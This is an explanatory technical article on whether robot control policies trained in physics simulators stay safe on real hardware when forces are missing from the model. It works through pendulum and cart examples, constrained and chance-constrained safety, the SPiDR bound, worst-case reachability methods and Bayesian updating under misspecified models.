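# Robustness of safe policies to unmodelled dynamics in sim-to-real transfer

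## Simulators, physical parameters and missing forces

Sim-to-real transfer means training or tuning a robot's controller in a physics simulator and then running it on the physical robot. Roboticists use it for walking robots, drones and robotic hands. A simulator computes motion from equations and from physical parameters that people have measured or guessed, and neither matches the hardware exactly. A robot may weigh more than its data sheet lists, or its joints may have friction that the simulator doesn't model. The safety question is whether a controller that avoids falls and collisions in simulation still avoids them on a robot subject to forces that the simulator models inaccurately or omits.

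### A pendulum in a simulator

A simulator stores a list of numbers that describes the robot at one instant: the state, x. For a pendulum hanging from a pivot, the state has two entries, the angle from vertical and the angular speed (negative when the pendulum swings the other way). From the state, an action u such as the torque of a motor at the pivot, and a set of physical parameters θ, the simulator computes the state a fraction of a second later:

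x' = f(x, u, θ)

Then it treats x' as the new x and repeats. Inside f sits an equation of motion. With the motor off, the pendulum's is

angular acceleration = −(g/L) sin(angle) − b × angular speed

Here g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), L is the length, and b sets the strength of the damping, a force that opposes motion and grows with speed. A running motor adds a third term for its torque. The parameters θ are L and b.

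If a pendulum with L = 1 m and b = 0.1 per second is released from rest at 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the equation gives an initial acceleration of −2.90 rad/s². A simulator with steps of 0.01 seconds sets the velocity to −0.029 rad/s, moves the angle to 0.2997 radians, and repeats the calculation from there. Because real motion is continuous, the steps add a small error of their own. Shorter steps reduce this error but require more computation.

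A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. For the pendulum, it could be one line, "push against the direction of motion". For a legged robot, it is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs motor commands. Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error, adjusting the network to increase the expected return, which is the average sum of rewards collected over a run.

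Policies are also trained in simulation because they learn by trial and error and fail many times before they succeed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and people to supervise and reset the robot, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot in a position where it cannot continue. A simulated robot can fall without damaging anything or needing someone to reset it. As, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPiDR* that simulation lets a policy learn from events that would be catastrophic in reality, and that modern simulators compress hours of real-world experience into minutes on a consumer graphics card. Thousands of copies of the robot can run at once.

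*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how a policy can score very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the hardware respond to the same action. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the reality gap and distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the real robot. One gap can be large while the other is small. For example, a pendulum policy that brakes early and gently may work about as well at any damping, so a large error in b has little effect on its performance. Transfer can therefore succeed even when the simulator is known to be inaccurate.

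### Wrong numbers and missing terms

Suppose an engineer trains a pendulum policy in simulation with lengths between 0.8 and 1.2 m and damping coefficients b between 0 and 0.1. For small swings, damping multiplies the amplitude by e^(−bt/2) after t seconds, so the most heavily damped pendulum in training keeps 61% of its amplitude after ten seconds.

If the real pendulum has b = 0.05, it keeps 78%. That value is inside the training range, so the policy has trained on very similar pendulums. If the real b is 0.3, which is outside the range, the pendulum keeps only 22%, and the policy has never trained on one so heavily damped. Both are cases of parametric mismatch, where the simulator has the right equation but the wrong number. In the second case, someone who measured the real damping could retrain the policy with the measured value or with the range widened to 0.4.

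Without the damping term, the simulator has only −(g/L) sin(angle). Changing L changes the period, but the pendulum keeps 100% of its swing indefinitely because its energy, ½ × speed² − (g/L) cos(angle), stays constant whatever the value of L. On the real pendulum, damping reduces this energy at a rate of b × speed². The mismatch is structural because no length makes the simulated swing die away. The missing damping is an example of unmodelled dynamics, which are forces or delays in the hardware that no setting of the simulator's varied parameters can reproduce.

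A structural error can be smaller than a parametric one. A real pendulum with damping coefficient b = 0.01 keeps 95% of its swing after ten seconds, so a simulator without damping is nearly right about it. If the real b is 0.3 and the simulator's range stops at 0.1, the error is large but purely parametric. Structural errors differ in how they are fixed, because measuring parameters or widening their ranges does not help until someone adds the missing term. A term whose coefficient is fixed at zero also counts as missing, because nothing that training varies can switch it on. In *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026) flew a drone with a suspended load both with damping fixed at zero and with damping among the unknowns.

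Damping is the simplest missing effect, but real robots have many others. Simulators commonly treat motors as perfect torque sources, as *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes, while a real motor responds late, sits behind filters that its manufacturer may not disclose, and loses torque when the battery voltage drops. Simulators also use rigid bodies and ideal hinges, but real links and joints bend and vibrate under load, and gears have play between their teeth. Airflow is harder to simulate, because turbulence depends so sensitively on starting conditions that even a very good model could not reproduce it exactly. Contact is hard mostly because of the computation it requires. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes engines that reduce this computation by using rigid bodies with simplified surfaces and leaving out much of how materials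 deform, grip and bounce. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, reports that current engines capture all of these effects only partially, and ranks such dynamic gaps as harder to remove than errors in geometry or calibration.

Whether an effect counts as structural depends on the simulator as much as on the robot. A motor delay is unmodelled until an engineer adds a delay setting, after which it is a parameter that needs the right value. Similarly, a simulator with a damping term may still not model friction fully. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) includes viscous damping (the b term), dry friction, magnetic cogging and outside loads in its equation for a real motor. It treats only errors in inertia and damping as a mismatch between two versions of the same formula, and the rest as extra disturbance. Viscous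 damping shrinks each swing of a pendulum by a constant fraction, whereas dry friction shrinks it by a roughly constant amount until the pendulum stops, so no value of b can reproduce the effect of dry friction.

### Coping with parameters nobody knows exactly

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulators whose parameters are drawn from a chosen range. For the pendulum, the training program draws a new L and b for each simulated copy, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the best average return over all of them. In practice, engineers randomise masses, friction, sensor noise and delays, hoping that the real robot will behave like one more draw. Vahs and colleagues point out that a broad range makes the policy overly cautious and a narrow one makes it brittle, and that because the range is fixed beforehand, the robot's later measurements cannot improve it. Randomisation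 also varies only what the simulator contains, so if the simulator leaves out damping, varying the pendulum's length will not add it.

System identification instead chooses θ so that the simulator reproduces recorded motion. For the pendulum, one good swing is nearly enough, since a period of about 2.0 seconds implies a length of 1 m and the rate at which the swing shrinks gives b. For the motors of a robot leg, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) separates three unknowns by how the motor responds to commands of different frequencies. Damping mostly affects the size of the response to slow commands, inertia determines how the response falls off for fast ones, and delay (3 milliseconds in that leg) appears as a lag that depends on frequency. An engineer can measure the fit by replaying the robot's recorded actions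 in the simulator and averaging the squared distance between simulated and real states, which Aljalbout and colleagues call offline replay error. If the simulator leaves out the pendulum's damping, even the best-fitting length leaves an error, because the simulated swing keeps going while the real one shrinks. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that identification may not work when the physical model is fundamentally wrong, as when rigid-body equations are used for a soft arm. For such cases they describe residual models, which are learned corrections for the part of the motion that the physical model does not explain.

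The remaining approach keeps the uncertainty and shrinks it while the robot runs. The controller holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, and updates it from observed motion with Bayes' rule. Write D for the motion seen so far, and x' for the state that follows when the robot takes action u in state x. Then

p(θ | D, x') = p(x' | θ, x, u) × p(θ | D) / p(x' | D, x, u)

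Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each parameter value by how likely that value made the motion just observed, then divides by a number that makes all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a pendulum's length is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0 m. Released from rest at 0.3 radians, the shorter pendulum should accelerate at 3.62 rad/s² and the longer at 2.90. If the sensors measure 3.0, with a typical error of 0.5, the probability of 1.0 m rises from 50% to about 68%, and further readings would make the estimate more precise. A controller with such a belief can be cautious at first and less so once it has narrowed the parameters down, as Vahs and colleagues intend. But the probabilities sum to one even when no parameter value in the model describes the real system. The belief is then misspecified. If the model omits damping, for example, the estimate of length can be biased.

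### Three requirements that go by the name "safe"

Papers on this subject use "safe policy" in at least three senses, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

The commonest in reinforcement learning is a limit on expected cost. Each step of a run earns a reward for the task and, separately, a cost for anything dangerous, for instance 1 for every step in which the robot touches an obstacle. The policy should collect as much reward as it can while the cost stays within a budget d on average:

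E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The factor γ, at most 1, discounts later costs. This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version appeals to As and colleagues because it separates safety from the task, so a faster finish cannot make up for a collision.

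A chance constraint asks something else, namely that a whole trajectory stays inside an allowed region with at least a stated probability:

P(every state from start to finish is allowed) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs must finish without violating a safety constraint. A single violation at any step makes the whole run count as unsafe, so grazing a wall counts the same as driving through it.

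Average-cost constraints and chance constraints are easy to confuse, but a policy can satisfy either one and fail the other. Suppose a pendulum incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 for each step beyond a limit of 0.5 radians. The first constraint requires an average cost of at most 1 per run, and the second requires that at least 95% of runs never cross the limit. If 80 of 100 runs stay within the limit and the other 20 each spend four steps beyond it, the average cost is 20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8. The policy meets the average-cost constraint but fails the chance constraint, because only 80% of runs stay within the limit. If 98 runs stay within the limit and two each spend 100 steps beyond it, the policy meets the chance constraint, but its average cost is 2, twice the allowed amount.

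A limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation, but it has to be strict. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of any unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per run would therefore guarantee 95% clean runs, but it would also rule out the policy with 98 clean runs, whose average cost is forty times that limit. The guarantee also needs an undiscounted count. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 adds only about 0.049 to the discounted cost, so a policy could take one unsafe step at that point in every run and still meet the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that constraining a suitable cost can imply the chance constraint,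 but that the two formulations are not equivalent. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that, in practice, it is often hard to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching unsafe states by limiting average cost.

According to *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), a controller that optimises under a chance constraint may choose actions that break the safety limit in the share of runs where violations are allowed, because doing so improves the objective in those runs. If a controller is safe with 95% probability, the violations in the other 5% of runs may therefore result from the optimisation rather than from accidents.

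The third sense comes from control theory and concerns where the system is allowed to be. A safe set is a set of states from which the controller can keep the system out of danger. *SafeSpace* (2026) gives the exact version: from every state in the set, some sequence of actions within the motor's limits keeps the system in the set for ever, and the whole set lies inside the allowed region. The set is smaller than the region. A pendulum at 0.45 radians has not crossed the 0.5 limit, but if it is moving outward at 1 rad/s and the motor can add at most 2 rad/s² of braking to gravity's pull, it will cross the limit at about 0.6 rad/s whatever the policy does. That state is allowed and already lost. (Some authors, Vahs and colleagues among them, use "safe set" for the allowed region itself, which is a weaker notion.)

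Engineers find safe sets by working backwards from the forbidden states, or they check at each moment that the system can still reach safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the second method, in which a filter allows an action only if the resulting state has a feasible backup trajectory to a region where a simple local controller is known to keep the system safe. A backup controller is a cautious controller that takes over when the main one is predicted to be unsafe.

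The engineer calculates the boundary between safe and unsafe states from the model, so omitting a force puts that boundary in the wrong place. If the model lacks damping that exists in reality, the real pendulum swings outward more slowly and has more safe states than the engineer computed. If the model omits a motor delay, the real motor starts braking later than expected, and some states the engineer computed as safe are unsafe. Knowing only that a simulator leaves something out is therefore not enough to determine whether the robot is in more danger or less.

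### Safe generalisation

Safe generalisation means that a policy keeps its safety requirement under conditions absent from its training. The requirement can be any of the three above, but it must hold under the real dynamics, whereas every average or probability computed during training refers to the simulated ones. The strictest version comes from As and colleagues, who require the expected cost on the real system to be within the budget "zero-shot", meaning that the policy runs on the hardware with no further training and no earlier contact with it. They also give a reason why passing in simulation may mislead even if the simulator omits no forces. Domain randomisation averages cost over the simulators. If nine-tenths of them give a cost of 0 and the last tenth gives 5, the average is 0.5, which is within a budget of 1, but a real robot that resembles the last tenth will exceed that budget.

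Staying safe when the dynamics change is different from maintaining task performance. Gao and colleagues use "robustness" for maintaining performance under disturbances and changes, and "safety" for keeping risks within stated limits. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise keep the cost budget as a separate requirement when they alter the dynamics, delays or sensor readings in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning.

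The pendulum shows how a policy can fail its task but stay safe, or complete its task unsafely. Suppose the task is to swing up to 0.45 radians without passing 0.5. With more damping than in training, the policy may push too weakly and stop at 0.35, which fails the task but stays within the limit. With an unmodelled motor delay, it may reach 0.45 every time but overshoot to 0.52 on the way. Its success rate would then be perfect, and the violations would be missed unless overshoots were also counted. A safety figure is equally uninformative without a task figure, because a policy that never switches the motor on will keep a pendulum hanging at rest within its limit under any damping.

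## Theory: guarantees for policies that stay fixed after training

A policy that stays fixed after training cannot correct itself when the hardware moves differently from the simulator, so the engineer has to build in a safety margin beforehand. As and colleagues prove a guarantee for such policies under the average-cost version of safety. Their method, SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization"), raises the training cost of states and actions where the simulators may be wrong. It relies on a bound that holds whatever force the simulator leaves out, but calculating that bound requires data from the real robot. During training, SPiDR instead uses an estimate made from the simulators alone, which can be far too low if they leave out a force.

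### From simulated cost to real cost

Write C_θ(π) for the expected discounted cost of policy π in the simulator with parameters θ, and C_real(π) for its cost on the robot. The proof compares the two one step at a time. From the same state and action, the simulator gives one distribution over next states and the hardware gives another. Let V be the expected cost that the policy would go on to collect on the real robot from a given state. If hardware steps lead to states with a higher average V than simulated steps do, the simulator has underestimated the cost by that difference. Added up over a whole simulated run, the one-step differences account for the entire gap:

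C_real(π) − C_θ(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of (mean V after a hardware step − mean V after a simulated step)

The average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with more weight on early steps. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, the total weight of all steps after the first. It equals 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, so a small error that recurs at every step matters much more when γ is closer to 1.

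V depends on the real robot, so the next step of the proof replaces it with two simpler quantities. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a simulator puts a cart at 2.4 m or 2.6 m with equal probability, while the hardware always puts it at 2.6 m. Half of the probability has to move 0.2 m, so W = 0.1 m. When neither system is random, W is just the distance between the two next states. The Lipschitz constant K is the most that V can change per unit of distance between states. If K is 5 cost units per metre, a shift of 0.1 m changes the expected cost by at most 0.5. The difference in mean V is therefore never more than K × W, and averaging over the randomised simulators gives the bound:

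C_real(π) ≤ average C_θ(π) + γK/(1 − γ) × average W

An example in the appendix of As and colleagues' paper illustrates the bound with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1 in the simulated probabilities. A robot starts in state 0 and after one step moves permanently to state 1 or state 2. State 1 brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and state 2 brings neither. Action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 in every simulator but 0.7 on the hardware. For action B, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The budget is 5.4. Domain randomisation selects action A, which earns more reward and has a simulated cost of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. On the hardware, action A exceeds the budget with a cost of 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, and only action B is safe.

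In this example, W is zero except in the starting state, where it is 0.1 because a tenth of the probability has to move a distance of 1. The starting state has a tenth of the discounted weight, so the average W is 0.01. K is 10, the discounted cost of staying in state 1 forever instead of state 2. The second term of the bound is 9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, so the bound is 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3, which equals the real cost.

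The proof needs K to be finite, which generally rules out costs that jump between values. For their quadruped, As and colleagues set the cost to 1 whenever a joint enters the outermost 25% of its range and to 0 otherwise. Two almost identical postures on either side of that threshold differ by 1 in immediate cost, so V generally jumps there, and no finite K exists when it does.

### A penalty that training can compute

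The bound suggests a new training cost, in which each step costs

c + γK/(1 − γ) × (largest W between any of the simulators and the hardware)

The proof by As and colleagues guarantees that a policy whose average simulated cost stays within the budget under this stricter accounting also stays within the budget on the real robot. Because W compares each simulator with the hardware, the result covers forces missing from the simulators as well as incorrect parameter values. It requires W and K, which an engineer can estimate only with data from the real system.

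SPiDR therefore uses the disagreement among simulators in place of their error. At each training step, the program runs the current state and action through n extra simulators with parameters drawn from the same range. It computes the variance of each entry of the predicted next state across the simulators and sums these variances. The training cost becomes c + λ × Var, where Var is this sum and the engineer chooses λ. The rest of the training is unchanged.

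Disagreement can replace error only under certain conditions, which As and colleagues set out in an appendix. With a chosen level of confidence, they show that

largest W ≤ C₁ × Var + C₂ × ε + terms that shrink as n grows

This requires a state space of finite diameter. It also requires the real dynamics, and every individual simulator, to be within a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ε from the mixture of all the randomised simulators. The KL divergence is large when one distribution often produces outcomes that are very unlikely under the other, and infinite when it produces outcomes that are impossible under the other. Finally, the n predictions at every state and action must lie, on average, at least a fixed distance κ from their mean.

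The minimum spread κ makes a suitable λ possible. In the proof, C₁ equals 2/κ and Var is at least κ², so a large enough multiple of Var can also cover the leftover C₂ × ε. The multiple needed grows without limit as κ approaches zero. As and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictions collapse to a single point, the variance underestimates any mismatch. They consider the minimum spread a mild condition because real systems have process and sensor noise. But the predictions come from the simulators, so hardware noise helps only if the engineer also simulates it.

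The theorem is also too loose to be used to calculate λ. Its proof assumes finitely many states. With 1,000 states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, one of the terms that shrink with n is still about 32 times the diameter of the state space, even though two distributions on that space can be at most one diameter apart. As and colleagues describe the appendix as "additional theoretical intuition" and choose λ by trial. They pick a range in which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost, start with the largest value on the real robot, and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

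### A cart that coasts

Suppose a cart rolls at 3 m/s towards a wall 7 m away. Every simulator uses the same equation, with thrust u and mass m:

acceleration = u/m − 0.5 × speed

Training randomises only the mass, between 0.8 and 1.2 kg. The real cart has no damping, so the mismatch is structural.

With zero thrust, the mass drops out of the equation. Every simulated cart travels 3 × (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.5 = 2.36 m in the first second and slows to 1.82 m/s. The predictions are identical, so Var is zero. The simulated carts never travel more than 6 m, so they never reach the wall. The real cart travels 3.00 m in the first second and hits the wall after 2.3 seconds. Coasting has zero simulated cost and zero penalty, so SPiDR would accept it.

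The original bound still holds here because W includes the 0.64 m by which every simulator misplaces the cart. The bound fails when Var replaces W. The cart example violates the spread condition because κ is zero, and the closeness condition because the hardware reaches a position that the simulators rule out, which makes the KL divergence infinite. It is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but it shows that an ordinary training set-up, with one uncertain parameter and an untested assumption about one force, can fall outside the theorem's conditions.

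The penalty also discourages braking, which would have saved the real cart. When the cart brakes, its mass affects its motion again, so the simulators disagree and Var rises. SPiDR adds no penalty for coasting. The same pattern appears in a benchmark where a cart swings up a pole. As and colleagues randomised the motor's gearing but not the pole's length, and found that the variance generally increased with the size of the action.

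An engineer could randomise the damping too. If the rate varies between 0 and 1 per second, the simulated carts coast between 1.90 and 3.00 m in the first second. The variance in position is about 0.10 m², so coasting now carries a penalty. This works well, but only if the engineer already suspects the damping. Widening the range of a parameter that training already varies is not a substitute. As and colleagues widened the throttle range of a simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy trained with plain domain randomisation still exceeded the cost limit.

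The coasting cart incurs no penalty in simulation, so raising λ leaves its penalty at zero and increases the penalty for braking. Lowering the budget also fails, because coasting satisfies even a budget of zero.

Another remedy is to push each simulated cart with a random force. A steady forward push of 1.5 m/s² cancels the simulated damping at 3 m/s, so pushes between −2 and 2 m/s² would include the real cart's motion, but pushes between −1 and 1 m/s² would not. The engineer needs to know only roughly how large the missing force could be, not that damping is the problem. The pushes have to differ from one simulator to the next and last long enough to affect the cart's motion. Adding small independent noise to each predicted position isn't enough. With a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the noise makes the spread nonzero, but the spread is the same whether the cart coasts or brakes. The KL divergence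 between the real and simulated positions after one second is still about 82, which makes the leftover term in the theorem more than 100 times the diameter of the state space.

### Planning for the worst case

In worst-case methods, the engineer specifies how large the model's error may be, rather than inferring it from disagreement, and the policy must be safe for every error up to that size.

In a robust constrained decision process, the policy maximises its worst-case return over a chosen set of transition models while keeping its expected cost within a budget d for every model in the set. So if the set contains the real dynamics, the policy's expected cost on the real system is also within budget. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) describes a common choice of set for robust learning without a cost budget. At each state and action,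 this set contains every next-state distribution within a KL divergence ε of the one in the training simulator.

This set can raise the probability of outcomes that the simulator already produces, but it cannot add new ones. If the simulator gives a 1% chance of collision at some step, an ε of 0.05 allows a worst case of about 5.5%. If the simulator gives no chance of collision, the worst case is zero for any ε. For the noise-free coasting cart, the set contains only the simulated outcome of 2.36 m. A set based on Wasserstein distance would include the real cart if its radius were at least as large as the true gap, which combines the 0.64 m error in position with the error in speed. To choose that radius, the engineer would have to know roughly how large the gap is.

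Robust processes are also hard to solve. Kim and Sreenath explain that an exact solution takes a lot of computation because the search for the worst model is nested inside the search for the best policy. To make the problem manageable, researchers usually let the worst model differ from one state and action to the next. A policy may therefore have to handle a cart whose damping appears and disappears from moment to moment, which no real cart would do. A cost budget adds another difficulty, which As and colleagues point out: the model with the worst reward may not be the one with the worst cost.

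Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a safe set instead of limiting an average. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the method. It starts from a model and a bounded disturbance and finds every state from which the disturbance can force the system into failure, however well the controller acts. The remaining states are safe. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, write the calculation as a game. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, negative once the system has crossed a limit. Then

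V(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, of the smallest h along the trajectory from x

and the safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least zero. (This V is a safety margin, unlike the expected cost in SPiDR's bound.) Li and colleagues suggest that an engineer can treat extra friction, for instance, as an additional force at the contact points. The method therefore needs no equation for the missing force, only a limit on its size.

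One of their tests shows how much the protection shrinks the safe set. A mass moves along a line, and its position and speed must stay between −2 and 2. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 and the disturbance by up to 0.5. At position 0 and speed 2, full braking stops the mass after a distance of 2, just inside the limit. If the disturbance cancels half the braking, the distance doubles to 4, and the highest safe speed at position 0 falls to 1.41. Over all positions, the safe set shrinks from 83% of the allowed region to 67%. The neural networks that Li and colleagues trained on this problem learned boundaries close to the exact ones.

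The coasting cart shows how much depends on the stated limit. Suppose its brake can slow it by 2 m/s². The damped model predicts that a cart moving at 3 m/s can stop in 1.52 m, but the real cart needs 2.25 m, so a controller that brakes at the last moment allowed by the model will hit the wall. If the engineer adds an unknown push of up to 1.5 m/s² to the model, the size of the missing damping force at that speed, the controller starts to brake 3.23 m from the wall and the cart stops with about a metre to spare. The margin is this large because the engineer has limited the size of the force without knowing its form. The worst-case push stays at full strength until the cart stops, while the real error fades as the cart slows down. A limit of 0.5 m/s² would be too low, because the controller would brake at 1.84 m and the cart would still crash. If the limit were above 2 m/s², the brake could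 no longer guarantee a stop.

Computation also limits the method, because exact solvers divide the state space into a grid and their work grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Ganai and colleagues report practical use on systems with at most six dimensions, whereas a quadruped with twelve joints has 24 for joint angles and speeds alone. Learned approximations handle many more, but among the main works Ganai and colleagues tabulate, none with an adversarial disturbance exceeds ten dimensions. The higher-dimensional works treat the dynamics as deterministic or randomly disturbed, or test in unfamiliar environments.

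Learning also weakens the guarantee. Li and colleagues trained one network to control a simulated cart with a pole, or a drone, and a second network to disturb it. Their final policies had no violations against the second network, whereas two earlier methods had many. Without disturbances, their policies performed about as well as those methods. But the second network only learns to approximate the worst disturbance, so a worse one could exist. Their convergence proof covers finite tables of states and actions rather than neural networks.

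Input-to-state safety bounds how far a disturbance can push a system past its safety limit. Kolathaya and Ames developed it in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) for controllers that use a barrier function h, which is positive inside the allowed region and zero at its edge. If the controller keeps h from falling faster than, say, a rate equal to h, the decrease slows to zero at the edge and the system stays inside. Earlier work on cars and drones had shown that sensing errors and delays could make such controllers fail, and engineers had added a buffer without a theory for choosing its size.

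Kolathaya and Ames add a disturbance w to the controller's input and prove that the system stays within a larger set, whose extra margin depends on the largest value of w. Their first example is a system that must keep x at or below 2:

rate of change of x = −x + x² × (u + w)

Without a disturbance, the controller can leave u at zero. But if w = 1 when x = 2, x starts growing at a rate of 2 and accelerates. Choosing u = −x² prevents this. With h = 2 − x, h falls at a rate of at most h + w²/4, so it never drops below −w²/4. This guarantees x ≤ 2 + w²/4, which is 2.25 for disturbances up to 1 and 3 for disturbances up to 2. An engineer who needs x to stay below 2 when w can reach 1 could design the controller for a limit of 1.75.

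The guarantee can be much looser than the system's actual behaviour. With w = 1 and the new controller, x falls at a rate of 14 when it reaches 2, so it never crosses the original limit. Tightening the limit to 1.75 would then reduce the working range without any benefit.

The engineer again needs a limit on the missing force, which must act in the same way as the motors. Missing damping on the cart qualifies because it acts along the line of thrust, though its limit holds only up to a certain speed. A sideways gust does not qualify if the cart can only push forwards and backwards. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) allows the disturbance to act in different directions from the motors, and uses the name "disturbance-to-state safety" because the input is a disturbance, not a command. Kolathaya and Ames concentrate on small disturbances because a guarantee for large ones may still let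 the system go far outside the allowed region.

### When the engineer knows what is missing

Engineers often leave dynamics out deliberately to make training faster. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study a drone that steers by tilting. In training, the drone takes on any commanded tilt at once. On the full drone, a separate controller has to rotate the body, which takes time. Their guarantee is a chance constraint:

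P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − k(e₀ + βR)/(1 − α)

Training in the simplified model ensures safety with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term of the bound is the loss from imperfect tilting. e₀ is the expected tilt error at the start, α is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and β is the error added per unit of change in the commanded tilt. R is the total change in commanded tilt over the run, and k measures how much a tilt error alters the probabilities of the drone's next position and speed. For example, with δ = 0.025, e₀ = 0, α = β = 0.5 and k = 0.1 per radian, the drone is safe with probability at least 77.5% if the commands change by 2 radians in total. If they change by 10 radians, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing, which makes long or agile flights hard to cover.

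The engineer doesn't need a model of the rotation, because tests of how well the drone follows commanded tilts can supply α and β. But the rest of the model has to be exact. Rabiei and colleagues assume that the drone moves just as in training whenever its real tilt matches the command, so the guarantee would not cover a model that omits air drag on its forward motion. The bound also relies on noise, because without it the slightest tilt error leads to a next state that is impossible in the simplified model. The less noise there is, the larger k becomes.

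Rabiei and colleagues tested one trained policy on a simulated drone with many settings of the tilt controller, and flew it from 100 starting points with each setting. The drone crossed the position limit only with slow, weakly damped tilt controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors. This supports the link between tracking and safety, but they did not calculate the bound for these flights, so the test doesn't show how close the bound is to the real failure rate.

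## Theory: updating a belief when the model omits a force

A controller that updates a belief about its model's parameters can correct wrong values while it runs. But if the model omits a force, the belief is misspecified and usually narrows sharply around a wrong value.

### Where the belief settles

Suppose a belief starts with two candidate values, θ₁ and θ₂, at equal odds. Each observation y multiplies the odds in favour of θ₁ by p(y | θ₁)/p(y | θ₂). If the logarithm of this ratio averages 0.1, the odds after 100 observations are about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1. This can happen even if both values are wrong, as long as θ₁ predicts the data better than θ₂.

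With a whole range of candidates, the long-run winner is the value θ* with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of the data:

KL(θ) = average over real data of log( p_real(y) / p(y | θ) )

If the model assumes Gaussian noise of a known size, θ* is the value with the smallest mean squared prediction error, so Bayes' rule behaves like least squares.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the belief ends up within a set of values that may contain more than one point, and that it need not converge within that set. For example, suppose the model allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads, and the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The two values are equally wrong, so the odds wander at random, and the belief keeps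 switching between concentrating almost entirely on one value and almost entirely on the other.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, treat the more common case of a smooth model with finitely many parameters and a single best value, θ*. As independent observations accumulate, the belief approaches a normal distribution around θ*. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, just as it would if the model were correct, so a narrow belief is not evidence that the model is right. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves versions of this result without the usual smoothness assumptions, for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameter.

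The width of the interval can also be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of estimating a mean with a model that assumes noise of standard deviation 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the estimate still converges to the true mean, but a nominal 95% interval contains that mean only about 49% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval contains it more than 99.9% of the time.

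Successive measurements from a moving robot are not independent. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives sufficient conditions for convergence when every hypothesis is wrong and the data have complex dependencies. A controller that acts on its belief also influences its next measurements, and this feedback can make the whole system unstable. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that such a learner's actions sometimes never converge.

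The best wrong value depends on where the data come from. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates this with a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. Friction and other losses, which the model omits, reduce the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan fitted β to simulated data from three ranges of effort, with these estimates and standard deviations:

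| Range of effort | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

With efforts between 2 and 6, the true efficiency lies about 5 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and about 17 after 91, because the belief narrows while the estimate hardly moves. The limits also differ between rows, so an efficiency learned at low effort is wrong for high effort, even if it is treated only as a fitted value.

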